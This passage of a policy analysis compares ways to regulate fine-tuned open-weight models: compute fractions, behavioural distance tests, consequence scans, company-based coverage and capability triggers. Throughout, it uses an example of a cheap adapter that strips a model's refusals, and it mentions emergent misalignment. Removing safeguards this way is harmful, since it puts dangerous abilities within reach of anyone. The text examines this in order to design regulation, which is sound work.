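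The open letter dates from 24 July 2026 and had more than 270 signatories by early August. It followed reports that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, an idea that Anthropic also opposed. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They do not discuss compute thresholds or who should be responsible for a derivative model. They might find it harder to agree on those questions, since they include both Meta, which publishes base models, and Nous Research, which is known for fine-tuning other companies' models, and a rule that reduced one company's obligations could increase the other's.

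The strongest pressure to close weights now comes from China and concerns security. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 about limiting foreign access, with options that included barring public release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models can be published freely, advanced ones must undergo a security review and the most sensitive stay inside the country.

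The ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It covers models deployed overseas but not access through a developer's servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. A developer could therefore keep its foreign customers by closing the weights and selling access. But the draft would exempt technology already public through open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), so a developer also has a reason to publish before the rules are final.

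*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 piece from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, examines this draft. It focuses on Chinese export policy and other countries' dependence on Chinese models, not on counting rules for derivative models.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted this since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the releases have continued. If the prediction comes true, it could affect fine-tuners more than any counting rule, because most of the capable open models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Without new ones, fine-tuners would have fewer base models near or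 above 10^25 FLOP and would build more of their work on weights already published.

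## Choosing a fraction, or a test other than compute

A law that exempts light fine-tuning but covers heavy retraining needs a threshold between the two. Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15 percent of the base model's compute, and the European Commission set the threshold at a third. Neither number comes from measurements of fine-tuned models.

### Where 15 percent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining". They assume that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general abilities, so they look for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably adds them. Their calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates training compute to loss, a model's error in predicting text. DeepMind researchers fitted the law in 2022 to models trained from scratch.

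1. The loss has a standard deviation of about 1 percent.
2. To be 95 percent sure that a model has improved, one needs a drop of about two standard deviations, or 2 percent.
3. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, a 2 percent drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute.

That gives 14.4 percent, which they round up to avoid false positives.

The calculation doesn't use the three families of fine-tuned models that they compared (Bloomz and Flan, which learned to follow instructions, and Minerva, which learned mathematics). If anything, these models are evidence against it, because their scores rose with less than 10 percent of the base model's compute. A footnote mentions another method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

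The calculation also leaves out a constant in the Chinchilla law. The exponent of 0.15 describes only the loss that further training can remove. The full formula adds 1.69 for the unpredictability of text itself, which makes up most of the total loss. The exponent also assumes that developers enlarge the model as they add compute, but a fine-tuner usually keeps the model the same size and adds only tokens. The table applies the full formula to a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

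| Training added to the base | Drop in loss, exponent alone | Drop in loss, full formula and fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| One third | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 9.9% | 1.5% |
| 300% | 19% | 2.7% |

If the 1 percent standard deviation refers to total loss, a fine-tuner would need about 160 percent more tokens, not 14.4 percent, to produce a detectable change. Either way, the smallest detectable change depends on how precisely someone measures, so a more precise test would justify a smaller fraction even though the models would be no more dangerous.

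Pistillo and Villalobos also rely on cost to spare small fine-tuners, but that protection weakens as the threshold falls. To exceed 15 percent of the base model's compute and bring a model from below the threshold to above it, a modification must use at least about 13 percent of the threshold. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that compute costs $13 million for a threshold of 10^26, $1.3 million for 10^25 and $13,000 for 10^23.

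The proposal leaves open who is responsible for a derivative when its base is already over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a reporting duty, modelled on Europe's two-week notice, once fine-tuning passes 15 percent. A legislature could build on that by adding a rule that leaves the base developer responsible below 15 percent and makes the fine-tuner responsible above it.

### Reinforcement learning and the one-third figure

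A fraction based on loss is a poor guide to reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A model can become much better at programming without becoming better at predicting text. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics test jumped after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as training its base model, but measuring the base model's loss would not capture that gain.

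It can also be hard to tell whether a modification exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably took under 10 percent of the compute used to train its base model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite a figure of perhaps 40 percent of o1's total compute for all its post-training, which would be two-thirds of the base model's compute. The estimates cover different amounts of training, but the first is below both the 15 percent and one-third thresholds, and the second is above both.

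With the exponent that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the European Commission's one-third threshold corresponds to a 4 percent drop in loss, but nothing suggests that risk changes at that point either. Hacker and Holweg concede that one third may look too high, and accept it only because they would add a second test.

An experiment could provide a better basis for choosing a fraction. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) outline one in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Researchers would apply one kind of modification in varying amounts to several models and measure how much each model's behaviour changed. If compute predicted the change well enough, a regulator could convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on compute.

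The answer would probably differ between methods. Training low-rank adapters takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. A well-founded rule might therefore need several fractions. The regulator would also have to decide how much behavioural change matters, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a policy choice and leave open.

### What a compute count now identifies

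Even a well-founded fraction would help only if total compute still identified the models that concern lawmakers. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which casts doubt on that.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

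"Most" allows for exceptions, and a forum user replying to backslashN notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. But Anthropic also said that many of its models used considerably less, so some of the leading models of 2026 may have totals not far from the 3.8 × 10^25 of Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model from 2024.

Compute is still useful for ranking models that one developer trained with similar methods and for identifying who can afford a large training run, but it is much less useful for comparing models from different years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Progress has since come increasingly from other sources. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence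 of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the strong models, but also every adapter for Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering only large developers, so coverage depends on the developer's size as well as training compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits partly by pretraining loss. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it may be a fairer way to compare base models. It would not help much with derivatives, because a model improved through reinforcement learning keeps the pretraining loss of its base.

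### Two fine-tuners

Two invented cases make the alternatives easier to compare. In the first, a hobbyist trains an adapter for Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of detective stories, which takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP and costs $16. Training the base model took over 10^25 FLOP, so under cumulative counting the derivative is also over 10^25 FLOP. In the second, the hobbyist spends the same $16 on an adapter that stops the model from refusing dangerous requests.

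The other fine-tuner is a company that has annual revenue of $2 billion and spends $300 million of it on AI research. It downloads gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized base of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and spends $8 million training it on programming. This adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 163 percent of the base's compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The company therefore easily passes the one-third test, while the hobbyist falls far short of it.

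### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the original and modified models and comparing the results. In their preferred method, the evaluator uses tests to assign each model a level in each of four broad areas of ability, then adds up the differences. Suppose gpt-oss-120b has levels of 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.5, and the company's version has 3.6, 3.9, 2.9 and 2.5. The differences add up to 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.4. If the regulator had set the limit at 1.0, the company would have made a new model. The detective-story adapter might shift one level by 0.1, far below the limit.

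Adding the differences helps detect changes made by a chain of fine-tuners. If two people in turn each raise the levels by a total of 0.6, the final model is 1.2 from the original. A test based only on the largest change in any one area could miss this if the two people improved different areas. The regulator would still have to compare the final model with the original, since each person moved it only 0.6 from the version they downloaded.

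The other method compares answers to individual questions, using a measure called CAPA that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. If the hobbyist's model agrees with its base on 97 percent of questions, κ is 0.91, where 1 means complete agreement. If the company's model answers 85 percent correctly and also agrees with its base on 85 percent of questions, they would agree 69 percent of the time by chance, and κ is 0.52.

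CAPA can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability levels because a general-purpose model is meant to do many things. The main problem with that choice for safety is that the adapter that removes refusals leaves the model's abilities almost unchanged, so the distance would be close to zero. They suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies, but leave that for later research.

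The distance also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. If the company's training had damaged the model by the same amounts, the distance would still be 1.4. A regulator concerned about danger would need to know which abilities had improved.

Testing both models would cost the hobbyist far more than $16 but would be a small expense for the company. The results would be better evidence of a significant change than the number of operations. The European Commission (2025) says the Joint Research Centre's work informed its guidelines. Since those guidelines treat one third only as an indicator, a fine-tuner or the Commission could already offer behavioural results as further evidence.

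### Compute plus a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add a "consequence scan", in which a fine-tuner below the cutoff would consider what could go wrong because of the modification. The method comes from engineering, where companies rank possible failures by how serious, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A major new risk would make the fine-tuner a provider regardless of compute.

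One of their examples is a company that fine-tunes a model on news reports about alleged crimes. The scan should reveal that the model might falsely accuse real people, and the company would then have the ordinary duties of a provider. A company that used well-chosen industrial data would usually have none of these duties. The full safety duties would apply only if the change affected systemic risks.

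The hobbyist's detective-story model would probably pass the scan. A model altered to remove refusals would not, because Hacker and Holweg say that changing a model's weights to defeat its safeguards is typically a substantial modification, however little compute it takes. The programming company would already be a provider because of the compute it used.

They would also have the base developer test its model in general conditions and publish the results, and the fine-tuner test the modified model for its intended use. If the modified model later did something harmful, investigators could give the same prompt to the base model. If the base model behaved properly, the modification would probably be at fault. This comparison is easier with open weights, since anyone can keep a copy of the base model. But it can mislead when a modification removes refusals, because the harmful answer appears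 only in the modified model even though the knowledge behind it came from the base developer's training.

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act through a substantial modification should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into national law by December 2026. They could then be liable for injuries, damage to consumers' property and lost data caused by a defect in the part they changed. Small companies would have the same liability as larger ones, although they would get simpler ways to comply with the AI Act.

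The scan of the training data and intended use may miss a change in behaviour that nobody expects. Hacker and Holweg reject an automatic exemption for small modifications partly because of emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Testing the model is more likely to reveal such a change, but costs more.

The test could also cover many more people than the one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as generally substantial and would make the fine-tuner a provider unless it shows that the risks have not changed. Many small companies use this kind of training with little compute.

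### Covering companies instead of models

A law could avoid counting compute to decide coverage by applying to companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an illustrative rule that covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

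Anthropic would qualify however little compute it used for a particular model. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably went on serving customers, but even if only a tenth was for research, Anthropic's research spending would pass $1 billion in about three months. The $433 million it spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023 would not have met the test without large research costs of other kinds.

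This approach also avoids having to decide when a modification creates a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models, with additional reports on major decisions in between. A developer that updated its model several times a day would not need to assess each version separately. The law could also cover risks that are not tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a valuable training method.

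A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. Neither of the two fine-tuners would be covered. That is sensible for detective stories, but the company could also spend $8 million giving an open model strong hacking skills and have no duties, because its research budget is less than a third of the trigger.

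A lower figure would cover more fine-tuners, but its effect would depend on what it measured. The company's $2 billion revenue is well above the $500 million threshold in the American state laws, but those laws apply the revenue test only to developers that already qualify as frontier developers by compute. Another version that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider would cover every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. A court would then face the original problem of deciding whether someone who fine-tuned such a model had trained it.

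### Capability tests as a trigger

A law could instead apply to any model that reaches a set score on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose that score were 100 completed tasks on ExploitGym, the hacking test that Z.ai used. GLM-5.2, which completed 39, would be exempt, and GLM-5.3, which completed 130, would be covered, even if the training between them had used very little compute. The programming company would be covered if its model completed 100 tasks.

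A test of ability would also require lawmakers to choose between a cumulative and an incremental rule, measuring either the derivative's total ability or only what the hobbyist had added. If a base model already completed 130 tasks, so would the same model with a detective-story adapter. Testing only added ability would exempt the hobbyist, but it would require results for both models.

Refusals complicate that comparison, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss-120b. If evaluators tested only the public version of a base model, an adapter that removed refusals could appear to add an ability the base already had. If they removed the base model's refusals before testing, the adapter might appear to add nothing, though it would still make the ability easier to use. The test would therefore need to record the base model's results both with and without refusals.

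Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly that developers could avoid the law by not looking for dangerous abilities, or by not disclosing them. The public depends heavily on developers for information about the risks. They also argue that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They would consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but advise caution.

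The law could require tests to reduce the incentive to avoid them. It would then need another rule for who has to test, since the tests could cost a small fine-tuner more than its training. That rule could be based on compute, company size, or a list of base models that had scored close to the limit.

### Which alternatives can replace the count

The table uses Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for every rule that still depends on compute. "Yes" means the fine-tuner would have duties under the law.

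| Rule | Detective-story adapter | Adapter that removes refusals | Company's retraining | What compute still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test | No | No | Yes | Coverage and responsibility |
| Ability levels | No | Probably no | Yes, if the distance exceeds the limit | Coverage |
| One-third test plus consequence scan | Probably no | Yes | Yes | Coverage and part of responsibility |
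| $1 billion research budget | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Capability trigger | Only if the base passes | Depends on how evaluators treat refusals | Yes, if the model passes | Nothing, or who has to test |

Company-based coverage and a capability trigger can replace the compute threshold. A behavioural test can replace only the fraction, because it measures whether the fine-tuner changed the model significantly, not whether the model is powerful enough to regulate. The consequence scan is used alongside the compute test to cover people the test would exempt, while adding a revenue condition to a threshold exempts people the threshold would cover.

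These rules can be combined. A law could cover the largest developers as companies and require tests from anyone else who heavily retrained a capable base. It would cover the programming company and require nothing from the author of the detective-story adapter, but it would still miss the adapter that removes refusals. Of the rules in the table, only the consequence scan clearly covers that adapter, and it depends on the hobbyist to run the scan and report the result honestly.
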